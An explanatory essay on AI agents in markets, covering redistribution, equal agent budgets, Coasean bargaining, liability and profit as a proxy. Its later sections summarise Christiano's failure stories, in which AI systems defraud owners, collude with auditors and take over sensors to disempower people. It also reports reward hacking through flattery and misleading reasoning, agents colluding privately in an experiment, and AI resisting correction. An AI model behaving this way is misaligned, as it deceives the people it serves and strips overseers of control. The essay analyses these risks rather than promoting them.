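Perrier accepts that bad delegates, manipulation and hidden quality are ordinary market failures, but thinks that AI will make them more common. For instance, if AI systems can forge certificates cheaply, buyers can't tell genuine goods from fakes, and both sell at the same price. That seems plausible, though Perrier doesn't estimate how often it would happen. When one of the theorem's conditions fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that the market is efficient, but the market may still be efficient.

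### Redistribute first, then trade

The best-known reply to the problem of unequal wealth is to redistribute money and leave prices alone. The second welfare theorem supports this by showing that, under stronger conditions than the first theorem requires, a market can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome once a government has redistributed wealth in the right way. If people think Ben should get the hour, the government can change the budgets and let the auction run, without capping the price of computing or asking officials to compare diagnoses with holidays.

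A payment that keeps people out of poverty may not be enough for them to outbid richer people for scarce things. Suppose the government gives Ben $225 and leaves Ana's wealth as it was. Ben can now offer $250, but he still loses to Ana's $500. For him to win, Ana's budget must fall as well, or someone must supply a second hour.

The theorem also requires transfers that don't depend on what people do, because taxes on work or investment may discourage them. Governments rarely know enough about individuals to set such transfers. If wages vanished, taxes could no longer discourage paid work, but most of the remaining tax base would be assets, many of which owners can move abroad.

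Another condition is convexity, which roughly means that people prefer mixtures to extremes and production has no economies of scale. AI fits this badly because training a large model costs an enormous amount, while running another copy costs much less. Sharp and colleagues note that only a few major technology firms can afford the training.

Perrier's second *Post-AGI Economies* paper (2026), published in June, asks what else the theorem would need in an economy with AI systems so capable that institutions can't keep up with them. The standard proof finds prices that separate what is possible from what people would prefer. Perrier shows that it can succeed only if seven conditions all hold. Convexity, or an adequate substitute for it, is one of them, and several others concern things that money can't fix:

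- *Rights that money can't replace.* Ben may want a human doctor to be able to overrule the computer's diagnosis. If no sum of money would make up for losing this right, a cash transfer can't secure it for him, and a law has to.
- *Manipulation between the transfer and the trade.* Suppose that Ben's money arrives on Tuesday and the auction is on Friday. On Wednesday, a seller's agent persuades him to want a miracle supplement instead. The prices and budgets are just as the government planned, but the outcome isn't. Ordinary learning doesn't break this condition, as long as the planned choice remains Ben's best one.
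- *Verification.* The government must be able to detect an outcome that only looks like the planned one, such as an hour on a slower computer than Ben paid for.
- *Changing participants.* If a society decides that some AI systems count, those systems might copy themselves, merge, rewrite their own goals or want different things in different settings. Someone must decide which of them count and which of their preferences to use.

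Perrier concludes that governments can treat fairness and efficiency as separate problems only when such conditions hold. Otherwise they must also assign rights and oversee the agents.

This weakens the reply without refuting it. The conditions are necessary for the standard proof, but Perrier doesn't rule out other ways of reaching the same outcome. Transfers can also do a lot of good without reaching any optimum. A sick person with $275 is much better off than one with $50, whether or not convexity holds. But a government would be mistaken to rely on the second theorem to justify sending out cash and doing nothing else.

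### Equal budgets for agents

Tomašev and colleagues suggest building redistribution into the market by adapting an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user would get the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power, data, specialised tools and priority in a queue. Bids would still reflect how much each user wants a resource.

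Dworkin's standard of fairness, the envy test, is that nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose that Ana and Ben each have $275 in this currency, and Ben buys the hour for $150, leaving him $125. He values the hour at $250, so what he has is worth $375 to him, more than Ana's $275. Ana values the hour at only $100, so Ben's hour and $125 would be worth $225 to her, less than the $275 she has. Neither envies the other, but in the original auction Ben would have envied Ana.

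Tomašev and colleagues raise two objections themselves. People without agents would be left out of the auction, and more capable agents might bid more cleverly or get more out of whatever they win. Sharp and colleagues give a fuller account of this inequality, in which people can differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Ana might have fifty good agents searching for bargains while Ben has one slow one. Adding identical agents brings sharply diminishing returns, so Ana's advantage needn't be fiftyfold, but giving them equal currency wouldn't remove it.

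In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of unequal budgets. Five AI coding agents, each with its own tasks and deadlines, bid credits for turns on a shared computer. In one version, one agent started with 500 more credits than the others. When the agents ran on the model GLM-5.3, the richer agent came first in 45% of rounds while it still had more than two-thirds of its credits, but in only 11% once it had less than a third. Kumar and colleagues emphasise this decline, but the richer agent still came first in 34% of its rounds overall, compared with the 20% expected from an even split. With some other models, the advantage lasted.

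The experiment also suggests that equal budgets might not produce equal access. Kumar and colleagues told the agents to treat bids as the main basis for deciding who went first. But agents running on recent frontier models traded favours in private messages, agreed to take turns and occasionally shut others out. Some that had bid more gave way to an agent with an urgent deadline, as Ben would have hoped Ana's agent would. Agents on cheaper models did very little of this. If the best agents form alliances that cheaper ones can't join, people with cheaper agents could get less access even with the same number of credits. The researchers haven't established whether these arrangements make outcomes better or worse overall.

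*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites two proposed remedies for inequality between agents. One is to provide everyone with baseline services, and the other is to use credentials so that agents deal only with others of similar ability. A good public agent would help Ben a lot. Matching agents by ability is more doubtful, since it would protect him from Ana's agent but might also keep him away from the best sellers. The paper adds that agents could reduce some existing inequalities, especially online platforms' power over their users.

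A special currency also creates a dilemma about whether people should be able to exchange it for ordinary money. If they can, Ana can buy Ben's credits, and wealth again decides the outcome. If they can't, Ben may be left with computing credits he would rather sell to pay his rent. Tomašev and colleagues would allow some exchange under regulation and human oversight. They also discuss local currencies that people can't exchange at all, or only up to a low limit. A low limit seems a sensible compromise, though it leaves some of both problems.

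### Who would enforce it?

Equal budgets give people a reason to cheat. If every user gets 275 credits, Ana can pose as ten users and get 2,750. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want people to prove that they are unique humans before they receive anything. Existing systems that check this include BrightID, which looks at a person's links to people it has already verified, and Worldcoin, which scans irises.

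For other kinds of cheating, they propose several layers of oversight. AI systems would watch the market and flag suspicious trades, a second automated layer could freeze accounts while it gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. Regulators could revoke an agent's credentials, and governments might ban dealings with unregistered agents. This oversight might well catch someone with ten accounts, but it is much less certain to catch a well-disguised favour between two agents, especially if the overseers are weaker than the agents they watch.

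The larger difficulty is getting the resources. Computer owners currently sell time on their machines for ordinary money. For Ben's credits to buy anything, the owners must contribute some of that time, or a government must tax the owners or buy time from them. An owner who contributes gives up income, and Ana will spend her $500 with one who doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues see a similar difficulty in keeping an agent economy separate from the ordinary one, because no company or government can do it alone and many would have to cooperate.

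There is still time to choose the rules for allocating resources among agents. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists technical standards that already let agents connect to a resource, pay for it and prove who they are, but it finds none yet for deciding which agent gets a resource that many want. An auction in ordinary money would be an easy way to fill that gap, and it would give Ana the hour.

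Tomašev and colleagues also recommend a stronger safety net outside the agent market, including unemployment insurance and negative income taxes, which pay people whose income falls below a set level. They doubt that retraining alone would be enough. Governments already know how to run such schemes, so this is probably more practical than a new currency. But unemployment insurance usually supports people between jobs, and a permanent loss of wages would require indefinite payments. To fund them, governments would have to keep taxing the owners of AI systems, even if those governments no longer depended on the recipients.

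## What happens to people harmed by trades they are not part of?

The couple above Nora's flat had no say in the deal that disrupted their sleep, whereas Ben could at least bid in the auction for computing time that he lost. The couple would have the same problem even if everyone had equal budgets and every agent understood its principal perfectly. An agent that is completely faithful to its principal has no reason to consider the harm its work does to others, unless the principal cares about that harm or a rule makes it matter.

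Pigou described the general pattern in *The Economics of Welfare*. One person provides a paid service to another and, in doing so, harms others who cannot make anyone compensate them.

### A flight that costs more than it earns

Suppose Carla runs a courier business and lets an AI agent choose the jobs. The agent finds a customer who wants a parcel flown across town by drone at six in the morning. For simplicity, the customer pays exactly what the delivery is worth to them. Carla would earn $10 after paying for the drone and the electricity. The drone would pass over 1,000 people, each of whom would pay 1.5 cents to avoid the noise, so the total harm is $15.

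With no rule against it, the agent takes the job. Carla gains $10, the neighbours lose $15, and together they are $5 worse off. The agent has made no mistake, since Carla wants it to take profitable jobs.

A government could charge Carla $15 for the flight. Economists call this a Pigouvian charge, a fee equal to the harm an activity does to outsiders. Carla would then lose $5 on the job, so her agent would turn it down. If the job earned $20, the agent would accept it, pay the charge and leave Carla with $5. The charge stops only the flights that do more harm than good, at least when people measure both in money.

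The law could instead make Carla liable for the neighbours' $15 loss. Her agent would make the same decisions as under the charge, but the neighbours would receive the money.

| Job and rule | Does the drone fly? | Carla | Neighbours | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 job, no rule | Yes | +$10 | −$15 | $0 |
| $10 job, charge or liability | No | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $20 job, charge | Yes | +$5 | −$15 | +$15 |
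| $20 job, liability | Yes | +$5 | $0 | $0 |

Both remedies are harder to apply than they look in the table. To set the charge, the government has to know that the harm is $15. If it guesses $5, the $10 job goes ahead. With liability, hardly anyone will go to court over 1.5 cents, so Carla's agent could reasonably expect never to pay.

Something like a Pigouvian charge already exists for agents that read websites. Their traffic costs the sites' owners money, and Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, has introduced a "pay-per-crawl" feature that lets owners charge agents for access. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, see it as following Pigou's logic. The resemblance is only partial, because the site's owner sets the price and keeps the money, and the price needn't equal the damage. The scheme also depends on the owner being able to shut out agents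 that don't pay, which people under a drone's flight path can't do.

### Paying Carla not to fly

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that economists had been too quick to recommend charges and liability. He pointed out that preventing harm to one side inflicts harm on the other. In one of his examples, a doctor built a consulting room next to a confectioner who had been using noisy machinery for decades. The noise disturbed the doctor's work, and a court ordered the confectioner to stop using the machinery. The judges thought they were deciding how people would use the land. For Coase, the economic question was whether the noise would harm the doctor more than stopping the machinery would harm the confectioner.

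If bargaining cost nothing, the two neighbours would get the same answer to that question whichever of them won in court. The same goes for the $10 flight:

- If Carla has the right to fly, the neighbours can offer her $12 to cancel. She is $2 better off than if she had flown, and they have paid $12 to avoid a loss of $15.
- If the neighbours have a right to quiet, Carla would have to pay them at least $15 for permission. The job earns only $10, so she doesn't fly.

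Bargaining leaves the drone on the ground in both cases, but the neighbours are $12 poorer in the first because the legal right affects who pays.

Bargaining can also lead to solutions that a charge would not. Coase imagined a factory whose smoke does $100 of damage a year. The owner could prevent the smoke for $90, while the residents could avoid the damage for $40 by moving or taking precautions. If charged $100, the owner would spend the $90, even though the residents' solution costs less.

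Coase did not believe that bargaining is really free, and called the assumption "very unrealistic". When a nuisance affects many people, he thought, the transaction costs may be so high that government regulation does better. The flight shows how much depends on them:

room for a deal = harm to neighbours − cost of bargaining − Carla's profit

| Cost per neighbour | Total cost of bargaining | Room for a deal |
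|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $100 | 15 − 100 − 10 = −$95 |
| $0.001 | $1 | 15 − 1 − 10 = +$4 |

If bargaining costs each neighbour ten cents, they would have to spend $100 to prevent $15 of harm, so they put up with the noise. If it costs each of them a tenth of a cent, the total is $1, and they could pay Carla up to $14 to give up a job worth $10. A deal is possible whenever bargaining costs less than half a cent per person.

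### The hope that agents will do the bargaining

AI agents might be able to negotiate at a cost of a tenth of a cent, which people can't do. Shahidi and colleagues observe that agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance very cheaply. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) goes further and describes AI as already collapsing these costs.

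Shahidi and colleagues write mostly about ordinary trades, such as shopping and hiring, but they warn that cheap agents can also harm outsiders in new ways. If an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, it makes sense for each person to send hundreds. Employers then have to sort through many more applications, and good candidates become harder to find.

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the fullest case for using agents to settle such harms. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows in detail what they want. If your child has asthma, your agent announces a high price for diesel trucks to enter your street. A truck's agent compares the price with the cost of a detour, then either pays you or sends the truck another way. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital,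 all the agents on the route drop their prices at once.

Krier prefers this to a ban because a ban treats slight and severe harms alike, and frivolous and urgent trips alike. A council that got tired of drones might forbid all flights before eight, including one carrying insulin. With bargaining, the insulin would still fly, and Carla's parcel would wait. Krier also expects agents to help people who are now too scattered to organise. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a group almost instantly and name a single price. (Sellers' agents might use the same talent to fix prices.)

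This is an attractive idea, particularly for the many small nuisances that people now put up with. However, deals among large numbers of agents may need more than easy communication. Imas and Krishnan ran a simple test in which each AI agent started with one good and wanted a different one. Barter worked when there were very few agents, but with 8 to 12 of them, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. A central planner helped slightly, and letting the agents write IOUs did little. When Imas and Krishnan added an exchange where agents could post bids and offers in money, every agent got what it wanted. The experiment didn't involve harm to outsiders, and newer models may barter better. But the agents didn't invent money, even though they could explain why it would help.

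### Free riders and hold-outs

Even with a perfect exchange, each neighbour has a reason to let the others pay Carla. Suppose $10 is just enough to stop her. If all 1,000 neighbours contribute, each pays one cent to avoid 1.5 cents' worth of noise. But anyone who doesn't contribute gets the same quiet for free.

1. People can keep leaving until 667 remain. If one more left, the remaining 666 would lose only $9.99 from the flight, and wouldn't pay $10 to stop it.
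2. With exactly 667 members, each pays almost 1.5 cents to avoid 1.5 cents' worth of noise, and gains less than a thousandth of a cent.
3. Taking part costs each member a tenth of a cent, which is over a hundred times the gain. So nobody joins, and the drone flies.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, made this argument in general form. Earlier writers had assumed that everyone affected would take part in the bargaining, but in a voluntary system people first decide whether to take part. In Dixit and Olson's model, the efficient outcome is possible, but even very small transaction costs can prevent it. Cutting the transaction cost from ten cents to a tenth of a cent may therefore not be enough to secure that outcome.

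*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports an experiment in which free riding reduced efficiency by less than Dixit and Olson predicted, especially in larger groups. It is unclear whether AI agents would be as cooperative if their owners had told them to save money. Dixit and Olson's own solution is a form of coercion. A town could require all 1,000 neighbours to join the group and pay their share, which would amount to a local tax.

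Hold-outs cause trouble when the neighbours have the right to quiet. Suppose Carla needs every neighbour's permission for the $20 job. Their losses total $15, so there is enough money to compensate them all. But one woman won't agree for less than $6, and Carla's agent can't tell whether she is bluffing or has a newborn who will wake up.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that if everyone must agree to a project, and only each person knows what it is worth to them, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls towards zero as the group grows. The proof requires some mild conditions, including that one person's value reveals nothing about another's. AI agents that negotiate faster don't remove this obstacle, because it comes from hidden information.

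Krier's answer is a bargaining club. Each neighbour privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone gets the same payment, so asking for more doesn't bring in more and may prevent the deal. This gives people less reason to bluff, but it doesn't help the mother if she is telling the truth. Carla's $20 comes to two cents per neighbour, but suppose the mother would really lose 50 cents. If the club lets her refuse, one person can still block the flight, and if it overrules her, she is worse off because of a deal she rejected.

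Krier also suggests a fee for people who keep naming very high prices, set as a percentage of the price they name. This would make bluffing expensive, but it would also charge people who name high prices honestly, such as parents whose baby needs quiet.

### Threats, starting rights and people without agents

Paying people to stop doing something gives them a reason to threaten to do it. Coase gave the example of a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. If the law lets the cattle roam, the rancher might keep more of them than he wants so that the farmer will pay him more to reduce the herd. Coase thought such bargaining tactics were only preliminaries to an agreement and wouldn't change how many cattle the rancher ended up keeping.

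That may be right about the cattle, but the farmer still loses money. An AI agent could also make threats much more cheaply. A rancher has to buy and feed the extra animals, whereas Carla's agent could announce a hundred flights that no customer had asked for. Even a flight that earned her nothing would do $15 of harm, so the neighbours might pay up to $14 to prevent it. Their agents would have to work out which flights she meant to make.

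A right to quiet would protect the neighbours from this trick, but it would encourage the opposite one. Coase noted that if the rancher has to pay for trampled crops, the farmer may plant in the path of the cattle to collect money for not planting there. The trouble and expense of bargaining discourage both tricks today. Shahidi and colleagues expect online platforms to deliberately restore some costs, for example by charging for each post, because agents could otherwise flood them with posts.

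Someone also has to decide who starts with the right. Krier accepts that bargaining can't settle this and calls it a constitutional choice. When people have little money, the choice can even determine whether the drone flies. Suppose the neighbours are poor and can spare only 0.8 cents each. Together they can offer $8, which isn't enough to stop a $10 flight, although they lose as much sleep as rich people would. A right to quiet would put them in a stronger position. But Krier points out that poor people may sell such rights for too little, like a farmer who lets a factory pollute because he needs cash now.

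Krier would begin with the rights courts have already established and let elected governments change them. For some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, agents would cast equal votes instead of bidding. Krier also proposes vouchers to give everyone a basic agent, and expects the quality of agents to even out, arguing that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But phones may be a poor comparison, since Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A basic agent might often have to negotiate with a more capable one.

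Some of those harmed can't have an agent in the ordinary sense. Carla's drone may frighten gulls off their nests, and its battery may leak into the soil and harm people who will be born in 2090. The gulls and the unborn can't explain what they want, pay Carla to stop or accept her money. A government could appoint guardians for them, with agents and budgets, but people alive today would have to choose what the guardians ask for and how much they can spend. Living people who don't know that something is harming them are only slightly better off.

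Krier would have the state forbid some dangerous acts outright instead of leaving them to bargaining. An attacker who wants to release a deadly pathogen, for example, has no interest in bargaining. The state would also enforce the agents' contracts, since a truck company might promise to pay for clean air and then refuse.

### Who pays when an agent does damage?

Cheap agents could also make liability work better, which may be a more promising use for them than bargaining. If an agent can file a claim for a tenth of a cent, all 1,000 neighbours can claim their 1.5 cents from Carla at a total cost of $1. Nobody gains by staying out, because each person claims only for their own loss. No single neighbour can block a worthwhile flight, and Carla earns nothing by threatening a pointless one. A court would still have to recognise a right to quiet, identify the drone's owner and catch people who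 exaggerate their losses.

Finding the owner may be difficult, because AI agents have no equivalent of a birth certificate or company registration. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity is an invention. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames on people partly to tax them, and a modern firm has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts. They argue that agent markets will need something similar, and consider two ways to make someone answerable for what an agent does.

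The simpler way is to register every agent to a person or company responsible for all its actions. Carla then couldn't excuse herself by saying the agent chose the flight. But few legal systems hold people responsible for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and the law normally limits a principal's liability to actions within the agent's authority. People are giving agents increasingly broad instructions, and if Carla said only "make money", it is hard to tell whether she authorised a flight at six in the morning. Hadfield and Koh therefore think new rules on liability will probably be necessary.

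The other way is to make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, so that the neighbours could sue the agent itself. The agent would need its own assets for a court to seize. The danger is that owners would give their riskiest jobs to agents with almost no assets. If an agent with $50 did $15,000 of damage, its victims would get $50 between them. A law could reduce this danger by requiring agents to hold enough assets or carry insurance.

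Hadfield and Koh also discuss records and licences. If agents had lasting records, others could avoid those that had broken agreements. But agents might learn to erase or fake their records, and a permanent blacklist seems harsh for one accident. Records would also help customers more than outsiders. Carla's agent could have a perfect reputation among people who send parcels even if it woke half the town. Licences could protect outsiders more directly. A government might require special training and testing before an agent could work in law, finance or critical infrastructure, and might keep the most dangerous agents out of markets.

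By late 2026, lawmakers had begun to address liability but left most of these questions unanswered. In 2024, the European Union extended its product liability rules to software and its later updates, and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law. Shahidi and colleagues call the directive the most advanced attempt so far to deal with AI liability. It covers defective products, so it should help people injured by software that goes wrong. But Carla's agent has no obvious defect, since it found her a profitable job, as she wanted.

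Responsibility for an agent's mistakes is unclear even between the parties to a purchase. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, which the think tank published in July 2026, finds that EU rules give little guidance on whether the consumer, the agent's provider or the trader should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong product. The paper also calls on lawmakers to clarify whether contracts made through agents are valid. Because it is about consumers, it doesn't cover harm to people outside the purchase. In the United States, the appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity treated the shopper as the one acting. That ruling offers at most weak support for making users answer for what their agents do to others, because the court was considering who had accessed Amazon's computers, not who should pay for harm.

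## Does profit remain a good measure of what people value?

Unlike her neighbours, who can't opt out of the noise, Carla's customers can switch to another courier. If customers keep paying her, she is probably providing something they want, so her profit is a reasonable proxy for the value they get. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that profit and other easy measures could become much worse proxies as AI systems get better at pursuing them. He wrote that none of his concerns was new, but much of the later debate starts from his essay.

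### Goals that trial and error can reach

Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. In Christiano's example, they can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because it depends on what kind of society he wants and whether Alice would help create it. No quick test settles that, so a helper has to understand the question. Christiano lists several similar pairs:

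| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading people | Helping them find out what is true |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

In a fictional example, Maya pays $20 a month for an AI tutor that teaches her Spanish. The company can find out within weeks whether a change to the lessons makes students more likely to renew. It might try ten thousand changes and keep the hundred that raise renewals the most. Some of these will help Maya learn, but others will give her easier exercises and more praise, so that she merely feels fluent.

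Companies pursued easily measured goals long before AI. In the comments under Paul Christiano's essay "What Failure Looks Like", Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether it described a future catastrophe or just current events. Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make an old problem worse, since a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure too. Christiano accepted that a preference for easily measured goals isn't a necessary feature of AI, but he thought it was a feature of machine learning, which mostly consists of trying many things and doing more of what works. Machine learning lets people search through far more strategies than before, without making them much better at judging results that are hard to measure, such as whether a student has learned anything.

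AI models have since become much better at hard goals. A chatbot can now often do a good job of helping Bob think through his vote. However, developers still train models partly on scores from people, other AI systems or automatic checks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit such scores, finds that models usually learn to look good to the evaluator rather than failing completely. For example, they may give long answers, flatter the user or present reasoning that didn't produce the answer.

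Christiano expects something similar to happen to companies. They start by making money from things consumers value, but as they find more ways to raise profit, he thinks the money will eventually come mostly from "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft."

Christiano also thinks the owners of these companies could lose out. Suppose Maya's uncle Luis has shares in the tutoring company, becomes rich and sets out to spend a million dollars on village schools. He hires AI advisers and keeps the ones whose reports please him most. After a few years, the reports are excellent, but his money has produced very few schools. In Christiano's version, investors end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact. The agents would then fail to serve human interests even in the narrowest sense, which is doing what the payer wants.

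### How a useful proxy becomes harmful

A small calculation shows why such a failure could be hard to notice at first. Say the tutoring company has 100 hours of staff time a week. It spends *a* hours making lessons enjoyable and *b* hours making them teach more Spanish. Students value both, and the first few hours on each matter most:

welfare = √a + √b, where a + b = 100

Students renew based on how much they enjoy the lessons, so profit depends only on *a*. The company starts by putting 10 hours into enjoyment and keeps adding more.

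| Hours on enjoyment (a) | Hours on teaching (b) | Students' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 30 | 70 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 70 | 30 | 13.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Profit is a good guide for the first 50 hours, because the lessons were dull and students benefit from better ones. At that point, an even split, student welfare is 14.1. After that, profit continues to rise while welfare falls, very slowly at first. Welfare drops by only 0.3 between 50 and 70 hours, but by more than 2.6 between 90 and 100, and full pursuit of the proxy leaves it at 10.

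In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result of this kind for AI systems that pursue a proxy covering only some of the features of the world people care about. In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. They reward only the first two because the others are harder to measure. Total welfare rises, levels off and then drops below where it started. This happens whichever two features the designers choose.

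The theorem is that welfare will eventually fall below any level one cares to name, provided that:

- Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can increase one feature only by reducing another.
- People always prefer more of every feature, and the proxy always increases with the features it includes.
- Extreme trade-offs are never worth it. If the system pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than the named level.
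- At least one feature missing from the proxy can fall low enough to do that much harm.
- The system pursues the same proxy all the way, and nobody changes it or switches the system off.

The tutoring company can't spend less than zero hours on teaching, so its students' welfare never falls below 10. The fourth condition therefore limits the damage. If welfare were log a + log b, it would have no lower limit, because log b falls without bound as b approaches zero. That formula might suit something people can't live without, such as clean water.

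Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they regularly change the proxy to cover whatever they care about most at the time, provided the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. The last of these conditions is the easiest to break. Students could reward enjoyment until the company reached 50 hours and then start rewarding teaching, but they would get little warning, since their welfare varies by only about 2% between 30 hours and 70.

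Other results suggest that how hard a system pursues a proxy matters a great deal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy unless people specify the proxy in astronomical detail. But if they limit the agent's capabilities enough, even a crude proxy can make things better than they are now. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that the outcome depends on whether extreme scores come mostly from extreme quality or from extreme errors in measurement. If a parent picks the best-rated of a million tutors, that tutor may teach very well or may only be good at getting high ratings. In the second case, a more thorough search can leave the parent with a worse tutor.

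### How buyers correct profit

Profit differs from the proxy in the theorem because buyers react. If Maya goes to Madrid and can't order lunch, she will cancel her subscription and tell her friends. If the company promised her fluency, she may sue. The quality of the teaching then affects profit, even though the company never measured it. This gives profit a big advantage over a measure like a police force's count of reported crimes, which can look better because victims have given up on reporting them.

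The correction works only for harms that buyers notice and can trace. Roughly, a harmful shortcut pays if:

saving > chance that customers notice × chance that they trace it × what the company then loses

Suppose the tutoring company could save $1 million by cutting its grammar lessons, and would lose $5 million in refunds and cancellations if students found out. They have a 50% chance of noticing and, if they do, an 80% chance of working out the cause. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × $5 million = $2 million, so the company keeps teaching grammar.

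Now suppose the tutor gives answers so readily that students slowly lose the habit of working things out for themselves. This also saves $1 million, but there is only a 10% chance that students will notice and, if they do, a 50% chance that they will blame the tutor rather than their age or their phones. The expected loss is $250,000, so the company still expects to gain $750,000. It can do this harm without knowing it, just by keeping whatever raises profit.

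The methods Christiano lists are especially worrying because several of them keep the correction from happening. Manipulated customers don't leave, and captured regulators don't investigate. AI agents could also help buyers by comparing students' results and filing claims, and it isn't obvious whether buyers or sellers would gain more. Experiments testing whether competition makes current agents deceive customers offer some early evidence.

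### When people judge only by results

Christiano's essay says that people will manage for a while by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses. Eventually that work also becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand it to AI systems, which pursue some easy measure of success in their turn. His later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how this might happen. ("Outer" alignment is, roughly, the problem of rewarding an AI system for the right thing.)

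1. AI systems design factories, choose investments and run supply chains that people no longer understand. People judge them by results, such as popular products and growing bank balances.
2. Some of the results turn out to be fake. An AI adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter that brought in no money.
3. People fix this by imposing a large penalty whenever a fraud comes to light, even years later. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually recognise as fraud.
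4. Drones steal, kidnap and extort, until new rules make it possible to trace each attack to whoever is responsible. Every AI system then has a reason to avoid harming people.
5. For years, this works very well. People are healthier and richer, and they add more cameras and audit the auditors.
6. But machines now build the cameras and do the audits. Human watchdogs still give warnings, but nobody can tell the real ones from the false ones.
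7. In the end, AI systems take control of the sensors themselves, so that the reports stay perfect whatever happens. The people are dead or powerless.

The penalties in the third and fourth steps work much like the ways buyers correct profit. They discourage any harm that somebody will eventually detect and trace, which covers many harms as long as people can still investigate. But they give a system no reason to avoid a harm it can hide forever, and may even reward it for learning to hide things. In the story, the world also changes faster than people can react, which violates one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions for steady improvement.

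Christiano didn't think this was the most likely future. He wrote that in the story, alignment is harder and the outcome worse than he expected, although society handles AI more competently than he expected. He imagined the events taking about three years from when the world becomes somewhat strange, and thought the story would be much less frightening if people had more time.

### Would people use AI to fix the problem?

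The researcher Carl Shulman gave perhaps the best reply to the 2019 essay in a comment beneath it. He thought a long period of gradual drift was unlikely because it would be unstable. If AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would immediately use them to build better-aligned ones and to undo damage such as social media that manipulates users for clicks. If people had already lost the power to do this, they would soon lose almost all control over the future.

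Christiano didn't answer this comment directly, but he had already agreed with some of it. He had written that, in his median outcome, people align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they failed, he expected them to avoid the most blatant disasters for a long time, because a weaker AI could spot the early signs of a plan to tamper with cameras. He had also accepted that the drift might be brief in calendar time, but he emphasised it because he thought it was the last period in which people could act.

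According to a later remark quoted by another commenter, Christiano came to see catastrophic versions of the problem as a form of power-seeking by misaligned AI, which he thought was the main way the problem could become permanent. That brings him closer to Shulman, since it implies that people could probably reverse bad measurement if it came without power-seeking. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he guessed that failures of alignment in general make the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation, allowing for the good chance that they don't happen.

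Shulman's argument relies on people being able to recognise a good fix when an AI system offers one. One commenter pointed out that if people can check the fixes, supervising AI was probably never very hard, and if they can't, a partly aligned system might offer fixes that only look good.

Recent evidence supports both of these points. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems devised training methods to reduce ten faults in other models, including deception and flattery. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on a test that the AI systems hadn't been optimising for. This closely matches Shulman's prediction. But public benchmarks already measure all ten faults, so they fall on the easy side of Christiano's table. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026)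 argues that much of alignment research consists of vaguer tasks that are hard to supervise. On these tasks, AI systems could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage the research.

People might also notice the problem and still not fix it. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, gives five reasons, which are easy to imagine in a country where AI tutors have replaced most teachers:

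- *Competition.* A tutoring company that cuts the praise and sets harder exercises loses students to its rivals.
- *Lobbying.* The companies spend some of their profits on persuading politicians not to interfere.
- *Real uncertainty.* Students are happy and exam results are up, so critics have only a vague sense that something is wrong.
- *Dependency.* Teacher training colleges have closed, and hardly anyone remembers how to run a class of thirty.
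- *Opposition.* The AI systems resist changes that would lower their scores, or persuade people that no change is needed.

The first three can delay a solution without preventing it. Clarke relies on the last two to explain how the situation could become permanent, and in the comments Rohin Shah agrees that these matter most. Current tutoring apps provide the least evidence for these two.

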